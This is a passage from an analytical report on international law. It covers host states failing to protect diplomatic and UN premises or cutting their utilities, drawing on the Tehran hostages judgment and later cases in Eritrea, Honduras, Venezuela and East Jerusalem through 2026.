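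Iran was still responsible for what its own authorities had failed to do. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention requires a host to take "all appropriate steps" to protect an embassy, and Iran had taken none. The Court judged what Iran could have done mainly by what it did on other occasions. It had rescued the same embassy in February and protected it on 1 November. Intruders at the British embassy were out again after a brief occupation on 5 November, and the next day militants left an Iraqi consulate on Khomeini's instructions. In January 1980 the authorities protected the Soviet embassy from a mob. The judges concluded that the failure on 4 November was due to more than negligence or a lack of means. They made four findings about the Iranian authorities:

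- They knew that they had a duty to protect the embassy.
- They knew from its calls that it urgently needed help.
- They had the means to help.
- They completely failed to do so.

The Court also held that this inaction breached article 25, which requires "full facilities" for the mission's work, and article 27, on free communication. A host can therefore breach article 25 by failing to act. But the judges did not explain what "full facilities" means, so the finding only indirectly supports a claim by an embassy that has lost its electricity.

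The second phase began when Iranian officials endorsed the occupation. On 5 November Yazdi accepted that Iran had a duty to protect foreigners' lives and property, but announced that the students' action had the government's "endorsement and support". On 17 November Khomeini decreed that most of the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the Shah for trial and returned his property. The Court held that the decision to continue the occupation made it an act of the state and made the militants the state's agents.

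This changed which parts of article 22 Iran had broken. At first it had broken the duty to protect the embassy. Once the occupiers were its agents, it was also breaking the ban on the host's agents entering without consent. A host that begins by withholding police can therefore end up violating the embassy's inviolability without sending in any officers, if the occupiers become its agents.

Iran did not appear in court, but wrote that the hostages were a marginal part of a dispute over more than 25 years of American interference, including the CIA's role in the 1953 coup. The judges replied that even proven wrongdoing by the embassy would not excuse Iran's conduct. A host that suspects diplomats of spying can expel them without giving a reason, or break off relations and close the embassy, and Iran had done neither. A host therefore cannot lawfully punish an embassy by withdrawing its police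 protection.

### A test for other withheld services

The Court found that Iran knew its duty, knew that action was needed, had the means to act, and failed to do so. These four findings give a test for any service that a host withholds by doing nothing. The judges applied it only to the protection of diplomats and their premises. But it suits the UN's agreement with the United States well, because that agreement requires the police to exercise due diligence and the authorities to use their existing powers over public services.

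Suppose a water main bursts outside a UN office and nobody repairs it for a week. A dated letter to the foreign ministry proves that the host knew. If the city repaired a similar break outside a government ministry within a day, it evidently had the means. The host has a better defence if its only crew was working at a hospital, or if the whole district was short of water. Such comparisons make the test hardest on hosts with a good record, because there is less evidence that a host could make prompt repairs if it has never done so.

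The test is for cases where a fault or a private group causes the harm, such as protesters blocking a fuel tanker while the police watch, or the attacks on UNRWA's compound in Jerusalem that began in 2024. If the government itself orders a supply cut-off, the facility doesn't need the test, because the order is already an act of the state. The only question is then whether the order breaks a duty.

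A host might also argue that the officials who wanted to help had no power to do so, which may have been true in Tehran. In an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, Laingen recalled that Yazdi wanted to clear the embassy and seemed to try, but no longer had the power he had used in February. Iran never made this argument to the judges, and it would probably have failed, because they assessed the Iranian authorities as a whole and Khomeini's instruction had been enough to empty the Iraqi consulate. A facility can still hold the state responsible when the foreign ministry is sympathetic but the interior ministry does nothing.

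The duty is one of effort, so a host can meet it even when the facility suffers a serious loss. In February the attackers held the embassy for over an hour and people died, yet the Court cited Iran's response as an example of prompt action. The November attack was an easy case because Iran did nothing at all, so the judges did not have to decide whether 20 policemen would have been enough, or whether a city meets its duty by sending one repair crew to a job that needs five.

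### The Court's orders and the release

The Court could rule only after the attack, and it depended on Iran to carry out its rulings.

| Date | Event | Days after the seizure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 November 1979 | Militants seize the embassy | 0 |
| 29 November 1979 | The United States files its case | 25 |
| 15 December 1979 | The Court issues a provisional order | 41 |
| 24 May 1980 | The Court gives its judgment | 202 |
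| 20 January 1981 | Iran releases the last 52 hostages | 443 |

In *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1979), the International Court of Justice unanimously issued a provisional order, an interim instruction that protects the parties' rights while a case continues. It called on Iran to give back the embassy, release the hostages immediately and ensure effective protection. The court issued the order only 16 days after the case was filed, but the attack had been over in about three hours. Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected the order the next day.

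In the final judgment, the judges held by 13 votes to 2 that Iran had violated its obligations, and all 15 ordered it to free the hostages. Iran again did not comply, and kept them for almost eight more months.

Ten days after the seizure, the United States had frozen Iran's assets, which Laingen considered the smartest thing President Carter did in the crisis. An accord of 19 January 1981 lifted the freeze on nearly $8 billion, according to HistoryNet, and in return Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States also agreed to drop its claims before the International Court of Justice. The Court had ruled that Iran owed compensation, but neither side ever asked it to set the amount. A short order, *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1981), closed the case.

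The United States could freeze Iranian assets, and it could sue Iran because both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the Vienna Convention. An international organisation can do neither. Only states can be parties to a case before the Court, so an organisation would have to rely on a member state bringing the case, an advisory opinion or its own arbitration clause.

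### What the embassy's own guards could do

The embassy had about 16 Marines for a compound of 27 acres, and several were abroad on leave. Their standing instructions let them fire only if they were in immediate physical danger or had an order from the senior officer present, and Laingen never gave one. They used tear gas and retreated behind a steel door on an upper floor of the main building. The attackers took more than two hours to reach that floor and another hour to get into the main vault. The staff spent the time destroying secret papers, but Laingen admitted they had begun too late, and the militants later pieced many of the shredded pages back together.

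Guards of this kind are meant to delay attackers. The U.S. Department of State's *Local Guard Handbook* describes locally hired guards as initial barriers who give early warning of an attack, and bases the number a post needs on how well the host protects it. The delay is useful only if help arrives. Sickmann remembered being ordered not to fire because help was on the way.

Seventeen days later an estimated 10,000 people attacked the US embassy in Islamabad, according to the DEA Museum's *Attacking America*. They killed two American servicemen and two Pakistani employees and set the buildings on fire while some 90 staff sheltered in vaults. An eyewitness account in Time describes a similar wait for help. The attackers broke in at 2.23 p.m. The ambassador, who was at home, told the staff by radio that the Pakistani army was a few minutes away, but they were still waiting inside more than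 an hour later.

More guns would not necessarily have helped in Tehran. Sickmann later wished he had opened fire, but he also thought that shooting would probably have got everybody killed. A former hostage attributed the staff's survival to luck in The Foreign Service Journal (2019), partly because no Marine had panicked and started shooting. In February the Marines had stood at scattered posts around the perimeter, where some had to decide alone whether to fire. Laingen, who was not yet in Tehran, believed they had killed at least one Iranian.

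Outside the fence, a facility's guards are too few, and they also lack police powers, so they can't arrest people or close a street. If they patrolled there with weapons, the host would have its own grounds for complaint. They also need the host's permission to import and license much of their equipment. Police can call in reinforcements from across the city and learn of a planned attack from informants, while a facility's guards have to manage with whoever is on site.

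The United Nations' *Security Policy Manual* (2024) gives the host government primary responsibility for security, with UN bodies adding to its efforts where the danger exceeds what it can reasonably be expected to handle. The UN's more detailed policy, *Relations with Host Countries on Security Issues* (2012), warns officials that citing legal texts is not enough to secure a host's support. They must ask the host to name contacts with authority to mobilise help in a crisis. They must also assess its capacity to respond, including through a yearly exercise, and report to the UN's security chief if its support remains inadequate. These routines also create evidence for the Tehran test, because a government that has taken part in the exercise can hardly deny knowing what the facility would need or what its own police could do.

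Guards can do even less about a supply cut-off. They can lock the generator room and watch the fuel tanks, but they have no authority at the substation, at the pumping station or on the road the tanker has to use.

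## 2007–2025: hosts cut supplies without entering

UNMEE, the UN mission on the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia, had about 1,700 peacekeepers, roughly a hundred times the size of the Marine guard in Tehran, but it could not get diesel once Eritrea withheld it. Brazil's embassy in Honduras lost electricity and water in 2009, as did the Argentine ambassador's residence in Venezuela in 2024. None of the three hosts took the premises by force. The UN mission ended, Brazil's embassy had power and water again within about a day, and the people sheltering in the Argentine residence stayed for months before they left the country.

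### Eritrea and UNMEE, 2007–2008

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a war from 1998 to 2000 that killed about 70,000 people. They then asked for UN peacekeepers, who patrolled a buffer zone 25 kilometres wide and entirely inside Eritrea. The Eritrean government therefore controlled the roads and fuel that most of the mission relied on. In a special report in April 2008, the United Nations (2008) recalled that both governments had guaranteed the mission and its supplies access through their territory in the ceasefire agreement.

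Ethiopia signed a status-of-forces agreement with the UN in March 2001, but Eritrea objected to several provisions and never signed one. The Security Council had allowed for this by applying the UN's 1990 model agreement provisionally. Under the model, a mission may import supplies for its official use without restrictions. The host should also help with water and electricity and, as far as it can, give the mission the same priority as essential agencies. Eritrea therefore had duties to UNMEE, but the most detailed ones were in a text it had not agreed to.

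Eritrea's grievance was about its border with Ethiopia. In April 2002 an independent boundary commission awarded Eritrea most of the disputed land, including the town of Badme. Both countries had agreed beforehand that the ruling would be final and binding, and both said they accepted it. Ethiopia asked for changes a month later, and in 2003 its prime minister called parts of the ruling "totally illegal, unjust and irresponsible". By 2007 Ethiopia said it accepted the ruling unconditionally, but it wanted Eritrea to withdraw its troops from the buffer zone before anyone marked the border. On 30 November 2007 the commission gave up on placing pillars, declared the border marked by map coordinates and ended its work. Eritrea accepted the coordinates, and Ethiopia called them invalid.

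Eritrea cut off the diesel supply the next day. Under the ceasefire agreement, the peacekeepers' mandate was to end once the border had been marked, and President Isaias Afwerki argued that this had happened. He told the Security Council in January that UNMEE had no role left except "maintaining occupation", because Ethiopian troops still held land that the commission had given to Eritrea. His argument had some basis in the agreement, but he had weakened it on 19 November by writing to the commission that marking the border by coordinates did "not represent completion of the process".

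UN officials answered that the commission was not a UN body and that the UN could not enforce its ruling, according to Sudan Tribune's *Eritrea calls for disbanding of UN border force* (2008). Non-aligned diplomats gave a political explanation in the same report, saying they thought some Council members did not want to antagonise Ethiopia, whose troops were then supporting the Somali government against Islamist insurgents.

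The fuel stoppage was the last in a series of restrictions that began almost four years earlier:

| Date | What Eritrea did |
| --- | --- |
| March 2004 | Closed the mission's main supply road to the western sector |
| October 2005 | Banned UN helicopter flights |
| December 2005 | Expelled staff from the United States, Canada, Russia and European countries |
| September 2006 | Limited fuel to half the mission's monthly needs |
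| 1 December 2007 | Stopped all fuel |

By adapting to each restriction, the mission kept its peacekeepers on the border but left them more vulnerable to further pressure. Without helicopters they had to patrol and move supplies by road, and after September 2006 they had too little fuel to build up a large stock. By the time Eritrea cut off fuel completely, the UN had known for 15 months that it was willing to use fuel against the mission.

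UNMEE responded by rationing fuel, which greatly reduced its work long before the fuel ran out. By late January it was running generators for only two hours a day in its camps and at some checkpoints, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Ethiopia and Eritrea* (2008). It cut back mine clearance and struggled to keep reliable contact between its posts. Its daily patrols fell from about 60 to around 20.

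On 21 January, Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, wrote that the mission had enough fuel to last until early March, as Reuters reported in the Mail & Guardian's *UN Ethiopia/Eritrea force may have to pull back* (2008). Eleven days later he told the Council that stocks would run out within a few days, leaving only a reserve for emergency evacuation. The January estimate probably included this reserve, which would explain the difference. In the second letter, the United Nations warned that the reserve would be enough to move the people but not all of their equipment.

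Because of the fuel crisis, Ban wanted the Council to renew the mandate for only one month. *UN Says Eritrea Cut Off Food to Peacekeepers* (Charbonneau, 2008) reports that some members felt a short renewal would mean giving in to "blackmail". On 30 January the Council renewed the mandate for six months, although the mission could run for only a few more days, and demanded that Eritrea restore the fuel. Eritrea called the resolution "irrelevant". Ban set a deadline of 6 February, and when no fuel had arrived by then, he ordered the move.

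### The peacekeepers try to leave

UNMEE (2008) announced that advance units set out for Ethiopia on 11 February and the main body followed on the 14th. Some convoys crossed without difficulty, but Eritrean forces stopped others and had let only six vehicles through by 15 February. That day the Eritrean company supplying the peacekeepers' rations said it would stop, leaving them with a few days of emergency food. The UN's head of peacekeeping, Jean-Marie Guéhenno, told reporters that it was becoming harder both to stay and to leave. The Council condemned Eritrea the same evening.

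Most of the peacekeepers never reached Ethiopia. They gathered in Asmara, the Eritrean capital, and went home from there. According to *UNSC Qualified Anger at Eritrea* (2008), a diplomatic cable from the US Mission to the UN, Guéhenno told the Council on 13 March that all 32 posts in the buffer zone had closed and that 702 of the 1,260 relocated soldiers were already in their home countries. He also said that Eritrean forces had held up 17 Indian army vehicles at a checkpoint for three days and detained two military observers for more than seven hours, and that local people had taken equipment worth $2 million from the abandoned posts.

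Eritrea's two explanations for the missing fuel were hard to reconcile. In a statement on 15 February, its foreign ministry dismissed the UN's accusations, called the matter a side issue compared with the Ethiopian occupation, and did not mention a shortage. On the same day, diplomats heard that Eritrea's ambassador, Araya Desta, had blamed a nationwide fuel shortage. The US Mission to the UN's *Eritrean PermRep* (2008), another cable, describes a meeting six days later at which Desta called the fuel a "technical issue" and said supplies would return if the peacekeepers went back to work.

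The shortage was probably real. *Impact of Rising Food/Commodity Prices* (2008), from the US Embassy in Asmara, described a "chronic diesel fuel shortage" in April and reported that Eritrea had enough foreign currency for only two to four weeks of imports. A shortage would have given the government good reason to ration a foreign mission, but it does not explain why the government also blocked the mission's own imports. The Eritrean official who dealt with UNMEE said he had recommended letting in fuel from the UN mission in Sudan, but no permission came. Desta justified the refusal by claiming that UN peacekeepers were involved in the black market and people trafficking.

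UNMEE also proposed keeping just four posts along the border and supplying them with fuel from Ethiopia, which would have required no diesel from Eritrea. Eritrean officials refused to accept a partial UN presence. They later said they would consider providing fuel only to move the mission's equipment out. These two replies are the best evidence that Eritrea was using fuel to control whether the mission stayed, whether or not the country was short of fuel itself.

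By March the Council was less united. South Africa's ambassador spoke of a "complete breakdown of communication" between Eritrea and the UN, and Italy's said the Council could not expect Eritrea to cooperate without getting something in return. The American ambassador, Alejandro Wolff, wanted the Council to consider measures against Eritrea but admitted the Council should have intervened earlier. Security Council Report (2008), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, thought members tacitly accepted that they had handled the border dispute badly, although they disagreed with Eritrea's methods.

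The mandate ended on 31 July 2008, eight months after the last delivery of diesel. Ban had offered the two countries a small observer mission or liaison office in Ethiopia, or an envoy in New York, but both rejected every option. Belgium's ambassador, who sponsored the resolution, said the mission was closing because it could no longer carry out its mandate. He blamed Eritrea's restrictions and Ethiopia's refusal to apply the boundary ruling (United Nations, 2008). Eritrea had removed the peacekeepers, but the Ethiopian troops it also wanted gone remained in Badme.

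### Brazil's embassy in Tegucigalpa, September 2009

Soldiers forced Honduras's president, Manuel Zelaya, out of the country in June 2009, and the speaker of its congress, Roberto Micheletti, took over. On 21 September Zelaya returned in secret and took shelter in the Brazilian embassy in Tegucigalpa, the capital. The embassy lost its electricity, water and telephone lines the same day.

Police and soldiers cleared the surrounding streets at dawn on 22 September, and some of Zelaya's supporters escaped by jumping the embassy fence. Some gas canisters landed inside the walls. VOA's *Acting Honduran President Will Not Confront Brazil Over Asylum* (2009) reports that about 70 friends and relatives were with Zelaya, while Global Issues' *HONDURAS* (2009) gives a figure of around 300 people inside. The higher figure fits better with later numbers, because more than 150 people left that day and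 about 100 stayed.

The Brazilian embassy's chargé d'affaires, Francisco Catunda Resende, told reporters that a diesel generator was all the embassy had left, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Honduras, police rout Zelaya's backers* (2009). The generator could replace the grid for about a day, and by early afternoon on 22 September it was running out of fuel. A Brazilian foreign ministry official, Renato de Ávila Viana, told American diplomats that the Honduran strategy was to "asphyxiate the Embassy". The US Embassy in Brasilia's *Brazil Shares Update On Situation in Honduras* (2009) records that Brazil had asked the Americans for diesel but feared that nobody could bring it through the security forces in the streets.

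American diplomats in Tegucigalpa contacted the Honduran security forces and arranged for electricity and water to be restored later that day. The arrangement also let Zelaya's supporters leave without fear of arrest. Seven embassy employees left as well, and the new authorities delivered food and drinking water to those who remained. This account comes from the mediators' own cable, *Zelaya's New Control Center* (US Embassy in Tegucigalpa, 2009), but the cable also reports that Catunda telephoned the next morning to thank them. A second Brazilian official, who told British diplomats that Brazil had asked for nothing specific, still called the Americans "quite helpful".

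The siege continued after the power came back. On 24 September the fixed telephone lines were still dead, although the embassy had some internet access and used mobile phones that the authorities were trying to jam. Staff could leave but not return, and the army would not let the embassy use its vehicles, according to the US Embassy in Brasilia's *Brazil Requests More Help in Honduras* (2009). Catunda had to ask the Americans to find out whether he could go home and then return to his mission.

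Brazil took the matter to the Security Council, which met on 25 September. The foreign minister, Celso Amorim, told it that the embassy had been under virtual siege, with its electricity, water and telephones cut off, and that a bailiff had come with a search warrant. VOA's *UN Security Council to Honduran Authorities* reported that the embassy did not let the bailiff in. UN News' *Security of Brazilian Embassy in Honduras must be ensured* reported that Council members called on the authorities to provide "all necessary utilities and services". Power and water had already been back for three days, so the Council's demand cannot have restored them. Amorim had asked for a clear statement mainly as a deterrent, and the demand may have discouraged a second cut.

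Micheletti's government had a serious complaint about Zelaya's use of the embassy. It wanted Brazil either to grant him asylum or to hand him over for trial, and it later gave Brazil an ultimatum to decide. In October it tried to sue Brazil, and the International Court of Justice's *Application Instituting Proceedings by the Republic of Honduras* sets out its case. Honduras argued that Zelaya was using the embassy for political propaganda before the November election, that Brazil was letting him call for insurrection, and that Brazil had not told it who was in the building. The Vienna Convention requires diplomats and others with privileges not to interfere in the host's internal affairs.

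Brazil's chargé, Catunda, privately confirmed part of this to the American ambassador. Catunda said Zelaya was running a highly organised political operation and had ignored Amorim's appeals to keep quiet. Some of Zelaya's guards had arrived with weapons, which embassy staff persuaded them to lock in a vault. Brazil had offered Zelaya asylum, which would have given his stay a clearer legal basis, but he did not want it.

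The application contains no justification for cutting off the embassy's water, and in it Honduras accepts that Brazil "rightly demands" security and inviolability for its premises. The day after the utilities went off, the new authorities also promised to respect the rules protecting diplomatic missions. They apparently saw no contradiction, because their officers had stayed outside the embassy. The judges in the Tehran case had said that a host can respond to abuse by expelling diplomats or breaking off relations.

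Zelaya stayed for four months. In October the Organization of American States (OAS), the main regional body, issued its *Condemnation of the Acts of Intimidation Against the Embassy of Brazil* (2009), which condemned continuing harassment of the people inside. Zelaya left for the Dominican Republic on 27 January 2010, the day a newly elected president took office, and Honduras dropped its case against Brazil a few months later.

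### Argentina's residence in Caracas, 2024–2025

In March 2024 six members of Venezuela's opposition took refuge in the Argentine ambassador's residence in Caracas. One was Magalli Meda, campaign manager for the opposition leader María Corina Machado. In July President Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in an election, although tally sheets published by the opposition showed its candidate winning by two to one. Two days after the vote, Argentina announced that Maduro's government had decided to cut the mission's electricity. In *Argentina condemns acts of harassment against its Embassy in Caracas* (2024), Argentina's Foreign Ministry reminded Venezuela of its duty to protect the mission and preserve its tranquillity, using the language of the article on inviolability.

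Venezuela then expelled Argentina's diplomats, and in August Argentina entrusted the residence to Brazil. Under the Vienna Convention, a host must keep respecting and protecting a mission's premises after its diplomats have left, but the state looking after the premises must be acceptable to the host. Maduro used this condition in September to revoke Brazil's authorisation. Brazil kept negotiating on behalf of the six, who were now living in a protected building with no ambassador, in the care of a state whose role Venezuela no longer recognised.

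Late in 2024 the six held an online news conference, which the Associated Press covered in *Venezuelan opposition members in diplomatic compound urge swift actions*, carried by ABC News. They described heavily armed agents watching them constantly, interruptions to water and electricity, and the arrest that week of a longtime local employee of the embassy. By their account, someone had also removed a fuse connecting the house to the grid. They rationed power from a generator until it broke down in February 2025.

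Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, called the group's allegations a "farce". The Argentine government made a formal accusation about the July cut, but the occupants are the main witnesses to most of what followed, and they were trying to persuade other governments to act quickly. Power cuts are also common in Venezuela, so an outage alone would prove little. The fuse is stronger evidence of a deliberate cut, because a failing grid does not remove a part from one house's connection.

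While the occupants were describing these conditions, Venezuelan officials assured Brazil that they would preserve the property's inviolability. Brazil's ambassador to the OAS, Benoni Belli, told other governments about these assurances, which he described as informal. If the occupants' account is right, Venezuela was keeping its promise not to enter while making the house steadily harder to live in.

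One of the six left in December 2024. On 6 May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the others were in the United States after what he called "a precise operation". Cabello said that the government had negotiated their departure. The two accounts differ on whether outsiders defeated the siege or the host decided when it would end, but in both the group left for some reason other than Venezuela restoring normal services.

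### Reserves against the speed of diplomacy

| | UNMEE, Eritrea | Brazil's embassy, Tegucigalpa | Argentina's residence, Caracas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services cut | Diesel; rations also stopped in February 2008 | Electricity, water, telephones | Electricity and water, repeatedly, according to the occupants |
| Reserve | Fuel for about three months, probably including fuel for evacuation | Diesel generator, low on fuel after about a day | Generator, until it failed in February 2025, according to the occupants |
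| Time until work stopped | Patrols down by two-thirds within two months; withdrawal began after 72 days | Most staff stayed home or left within two days, largely because of the cordon | Venezuela had already expelled the diplomats |
| Outside response | Security Council demanded fuel after 60 days | American mediation within about a day; Security Council statement after four days | Argentine appeals through the OAS; Brazilian talks with Venezuela |
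| Result | Mission left; mandate ended after eight months | Power and water restored; telephones and access still restricted | Occupants left the country about nine months after the first reported cut |

UNMEE had by far the largest fuel reserve of the three institutions, but it was the only one the host drove out completely. A reserve gives diplomats time to negotiate, but it doesn't make the host more willing to restore supplies. That time did little for the UN in Eritrea because nobody found terms Eritrea would accept. In Tegucigalpa, a generator that could barely last a day was enough because someone reached an agreement within a day.

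The UN also started slowly. Its mission wrote to the Eritrean official in charge of relations with it on 24 December, 23 days after the cut, and met him two days later. Ban appealed to President Isaias on the 51st day, when the mission had already used more than half of its reserve, and the Council made its demand nine days after that. An earlier appeal might have achieved nothing, since Isaias never answered the one he received, but a facility uses up fuel while it waits to see whether a cut-off is a misunderstanding.

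The whole tank is not available for waiting. A mission that may have to leave must keep enough fuel to do so, and the time it has for negotiation depends on the rest:

days for negotiation = (fuel in stock − fuel needed to leave) ÷ fuel used per day

Suppose a mission has 90,000 litres of fuel, uses 1,000 litres a day and needs 20,000 to drive out. It can negotiate for 70 days, although its tanks would last 90. If it negotiates until day 80, it can no longer take everyone out without the host's help. Halving consumption from the first day would give it 140 days to negotiate, but it would be able to do much less during that time.

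Even this calculation holds only if the road is open. UNMEE had saved fuel for its evacuation, but Eritrean soldiers still stopped its convoys at the border. The peacekeepers needed Eritrea's permission to leave as well as to stay, which gave Eritrea more leverage over the mission. They also needed more fuel to remove their heavy equipment, and only Eritrea could provide it or let it in.

A facility with a large stock of one supply can still run out of another. With a year's diesel, UNMEE could have kept its generators running past February, but its rations would have run out a few days after the food company withdrew. Brazil's embassy had a generator for electricity and mobile phones to replace its dead phone lines, and Viana expected it to need food and water next. A facility can last only as long as the supply that runs out first, and a host that controls the road can choose which supply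 that is.

### Why services returned in Honduras

The host's aims seem to explain more than the size of the reserve does. Micheletti's government wanted Zelaya in custody or out of politics, and it had no apparent interest in closing Brazil's embassy. It could restore the electricity and still keep him surrounded. The American arrangement also helped the government by removing more than half of Zelaya's supporters from the building. Eritrea wanted Ethiopian troops off its land, but the UN could not deliver that, so it wanted the peacekeepers gone. Restoring the diesel would have kept the mission in place without achieving either of Eritrea's aims.

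The mediator's influence probably mattered too. American diplomats in Tegucigalpa had working contacts with the Honduran security forces, and the new government badly needed foreign recognition before the November election. Eritrea had less to lose, because it had ordered the American aid agency out in 2005 and pursued a policy of self-reliance. In Caracas, the government trying to help had lost its authorisation to guard the house.

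Mediation may have mattered less than this account suggests. The Honduran cut was crude and visible, and it affected a large regional power whose leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly at the time, so Micheletti might have restored the water within a few days without any American telephone calls. His government also conceded only what mattered least to it. It kept control of the gate, the telephones and the embassy's vehicles, so the embassy's position improved less than the word "restoration" implies.

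The Caracas case fits the explanation based on the host's aims, although the evidence is weaker. Venezuela, like Honduras, was after the people inside. It did not need to make the building permanently uninhabitable, and intermittent cuts kept up the pressure without a dramatic event that might unite other governments. A long siege with occasional electricity can suit a host better than a complete cut-off, which forces everyone to decide quickly.

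These cases differ in too many ways to separate the causes. One involved a military mission spread over a border zone, and the other two involved political fugitives in city buildings. A host would have a different motive for cutting supplies to a laboratory or an office with no wanted politician inside. It might want money, a policy change or the electricity itself.

The three known cases are also a selected sample. They are known because the Security Council or the OAS discussed them, journalists stood outside, or American cables later became public. If a ministry has a building disconnected for an hour and an ambassador settles the matter by telephone, outsiders probably never hear of it. Nor do they hear about an organisation that gives up a project after a quiet warning about its fuel permit, although getting its way without a cut-off would be the best result for the host. Facilities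 with large reserves may also be missing, because a host that expects a cut-off to fail has little reason to try one. One restoration and two departures are therefore not a reliable guide to how often cut-offs succeed.

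## 2024–2026: Israel's law against supplying UNRWA

UNRWA, which runs schools and clinics for Palestinian refugees, had its headquarters in Sheikh Jarrah, East Jerusalem. Israel captured East Jerusalem in 1967 and considers it Israeli territory, while the UN considers it occupied. On the evening of 9 May 2024, Israeli residents twice set fire to the edge of the compound while UN staff were inside. In UN News' *‘Outrageous’ arson attack forces UNRWA to temporarily shutter East Jerusalem compound* (2024), Philippe Lazzarini, then the agency's head, said the staff had to put out the fire themselves because Israeli firefighters and police took "a while" to turn up.

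The delay was dangerous because the compound had its own petrol and diesel station. A crowd outside, accompanied by armed men, chanted "Burn down the United Nations", Lazzarini said in a statement reprinted in Pearls and Irritations' *“Burn down the United Nations” chant Israeli mob in UNRWA HQ attack*. Keystone-SDA (2024) reported that nobody was hurt, but that Lazzarini closed the compound until "proper security" returned.

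Protesters had gathered outside the compound for two months and had thrown stones at UNRWA workers the week before, according to The New Arab's *UN agency says closing east Jerusalem HQ after arson by Israeli extremists* (2024). Lazzarini added that extremists had threatened staff with guns several times. Israel therefore knew that the compound needed protection, and such knowledge was one of the findings against Iran in the Tehran case. Unlike the Iranian police, who did nothing, the Israeli police did come. Lazzarini did not say how long they took, so it is hard to tell whether Israel failed in its duty or only responded slowly.

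UN Geneva's *World News in Brief* (2024) reports another arson attempt on 13 May, this time by Israeli children and young people. After the fires four days earlier, the police could no longer claim to be unaware of the danger.

### Why the first laws left the power on

Israel accuses UNRWA of employing members of Hamas, which led the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In October 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws against the agency. One banned UNRWA's activities in the territory Israel considers its own. The other barred Israeli authorities from any contact with UNRWA and ended a 1967 agreement on its work in the West Bank and Gaza, in which Israel had promised to protect the agency's staff and buildings. Both laws took effect at the end of January 2025.

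UNRWA's buildings in East Jerusalem kept their electricity and water for another year. Officials had asked whether supplying a building counted as "contact" with the agency, and the government's legal position was that it did not. According to the explanatory notes to the later bill, in the Knesset's *Approved in final readings* (2025), electricity and water are essential services that can be cut off only under an explicit provision in Israeli law, so a general ban on dealing with UNRWA was not enough to stop the supply.

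The government then set out to make the ban explicit. By July 2025 the energy and housing ministries were backing a bill to cut off supplies to UNRWA and seize two of its properties in Jerusalem, according to The New Arab's *Israel to cut utilities, seize UNRWA sites in Jerusalem* (2025). The bill passed its first reading by 28 votes to 8 on 19 November, according to the Palestinian news agency WAFA's *Knesset approves first reading of bill to cut UNRWA access* (2025). It became law by 59 votes to 7 on 29 December. In October, before both votes, the International Court of Justice had advised that Israel must respect UNRWA's immunities in the occupied territory.

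### A rule about the name on the account

The amendment bars providers from supplying electricity or water to a property where UNRWA is the registered customer. The Jerusalem Post reports that it also blocks communications, banking and financial services, and UNRWA (2026) lists fuel as well. A facility that lost its grid connection could therefore have trouble buying diesel for a generator or paying for it through an Israeli bank.

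The October 2024 ban on contact applied to state authorities and others performing public duties by law, whereas the supply ban applies to providers regardless of who owns them. On 5 January 2026 the energy minister, Eli Cohen, told the Israel Electric Corporation and Hagihon, Jerusalem's water company, to begin disconnecting UNRWA (Baruch, 2026, *Israel begins process to disconnect UNRWA facilities in Jerusalem*).

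On 11 January, the Jerusalem District Electricity Company signed a letter in Arabic telling UNRWA that the law obliged it to stop supplying ten facilities, according to Jerusalem Story's *UNRWA at Risk of Withering Away in East Jerusalem* (2026). The company, which supplies East Jerusalem and many of its suburbs, is Palestinian-run and had no obvious reason of its own to disconnect clinics and schools for Palestinian refugees.

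A rule based on the customer's name is also easy to enforce, because the company can search its billing records and does not have to judge what happens inside a building. Hagihon gave the registered name as its reason for cutting off the water, according to the Palestinian newspaper Al-Quds' report on the notices, *Who is affected by the electricity and water cut-off to UNRWA institutions* (2026).

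As the Knesset described it, the ban would not disconnect a building if a landlord held the account. Adalah (2026), a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, described the ban more broadly, as covering any property where UNRWA is a customer "or even indirectly active". Cohen also ordered a search for further UNRWA facilities, so he seems to have expected the first list to be incomplete. There are no public reports that UNRWA avoided the ban by moving an account into someone else's name.

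### Notices and disconnections in January 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 January | Cohen orders the disconnections to begin |
| 8 January | Hagihon gives 15 days' notice that it will cut off the water |
| 11–12 January | The Jerusalem District Electricity Company sends its warnings |
| 12 January | Police order UNRWA's Old City health centre to close for 30 days |
| 20 January | Israeli authorities begin demolishing the headquarters |
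| 27–28 January | UNRWA facilities across East Jerusalem lose electricity and water |
| 4 February | Cohen watches workers cut off the water at the headquarters site |

UNRWA had about two weeks' notice, whereas Eritrea had cut off the UN peacekeepers' diesel without comparable warning. But the notice was little help in finding another supplier, because the ban applied to all of them.

The electricity company's list included schools, clinics and a training centre. Al-Quds gives a fuller list of the buildings under threat: UNRWA's camp office, three schools, a clinic and a waste compactor in Shu'fat refugee camp, and, elsewhere in the city, the headquarters, the Old City health centre, the Kalandia Training Centre and schools in Silwan and Sur Baher. According to The Jerusalem Post, the state later told Israel's Supreme Court that on 28 January the company had disconnected all ten properties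 on its list. The UN humanitarian coordination office's *Humanitarian Situation Update #356* (OCHA, 2026) dates the electricity and water cuts to 27 and 28 January and confirms that they reached Shu'fat camp.

A school in the Jordan Valley also lost its electricity after the amendment took effect, according to the Danish Immigration Service and Danish Refugee Council's *The West Bank* (2026). The school is in Area C, the part of the West Bank that Israel controls but has not annexed, and the Israeli electricity company had supplied it. The amendment was formally aimed at territory that Israel considers its own, so it should not have affected this school. The report does not explain the cutoff, which may have been a mistake. The most likely reason is that the company searched its customer records for UNRWA's name, and its network extends beyond the boundary Israel draws around Jerusalem.

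### What the cuts did, and what other measures did

Many of the buildings that lost power had already stopped working for other reasons:

| Site | Before the cuts | Effect of losing supplies | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Jerusalem schools | Closed since May 2025 | No lessons left to interrupt | Municipal workers entered the Shu'fat schools in August 2026 |
| Old City health centre | Closed by police on 12 January | Made reopening harder | UNRWA feared it would never reopen |
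| Headquarters | Demolition began on 20 January | Almost none | Reported plans for about 1,400 homes |
| Shu'fat health centre | Treating patients | Probably serious | Municipal workers entered in August 2026 |
| Kalandia Training Centre | About 350 trainees | Did not stop the training | Seized on 25 August 2026 |
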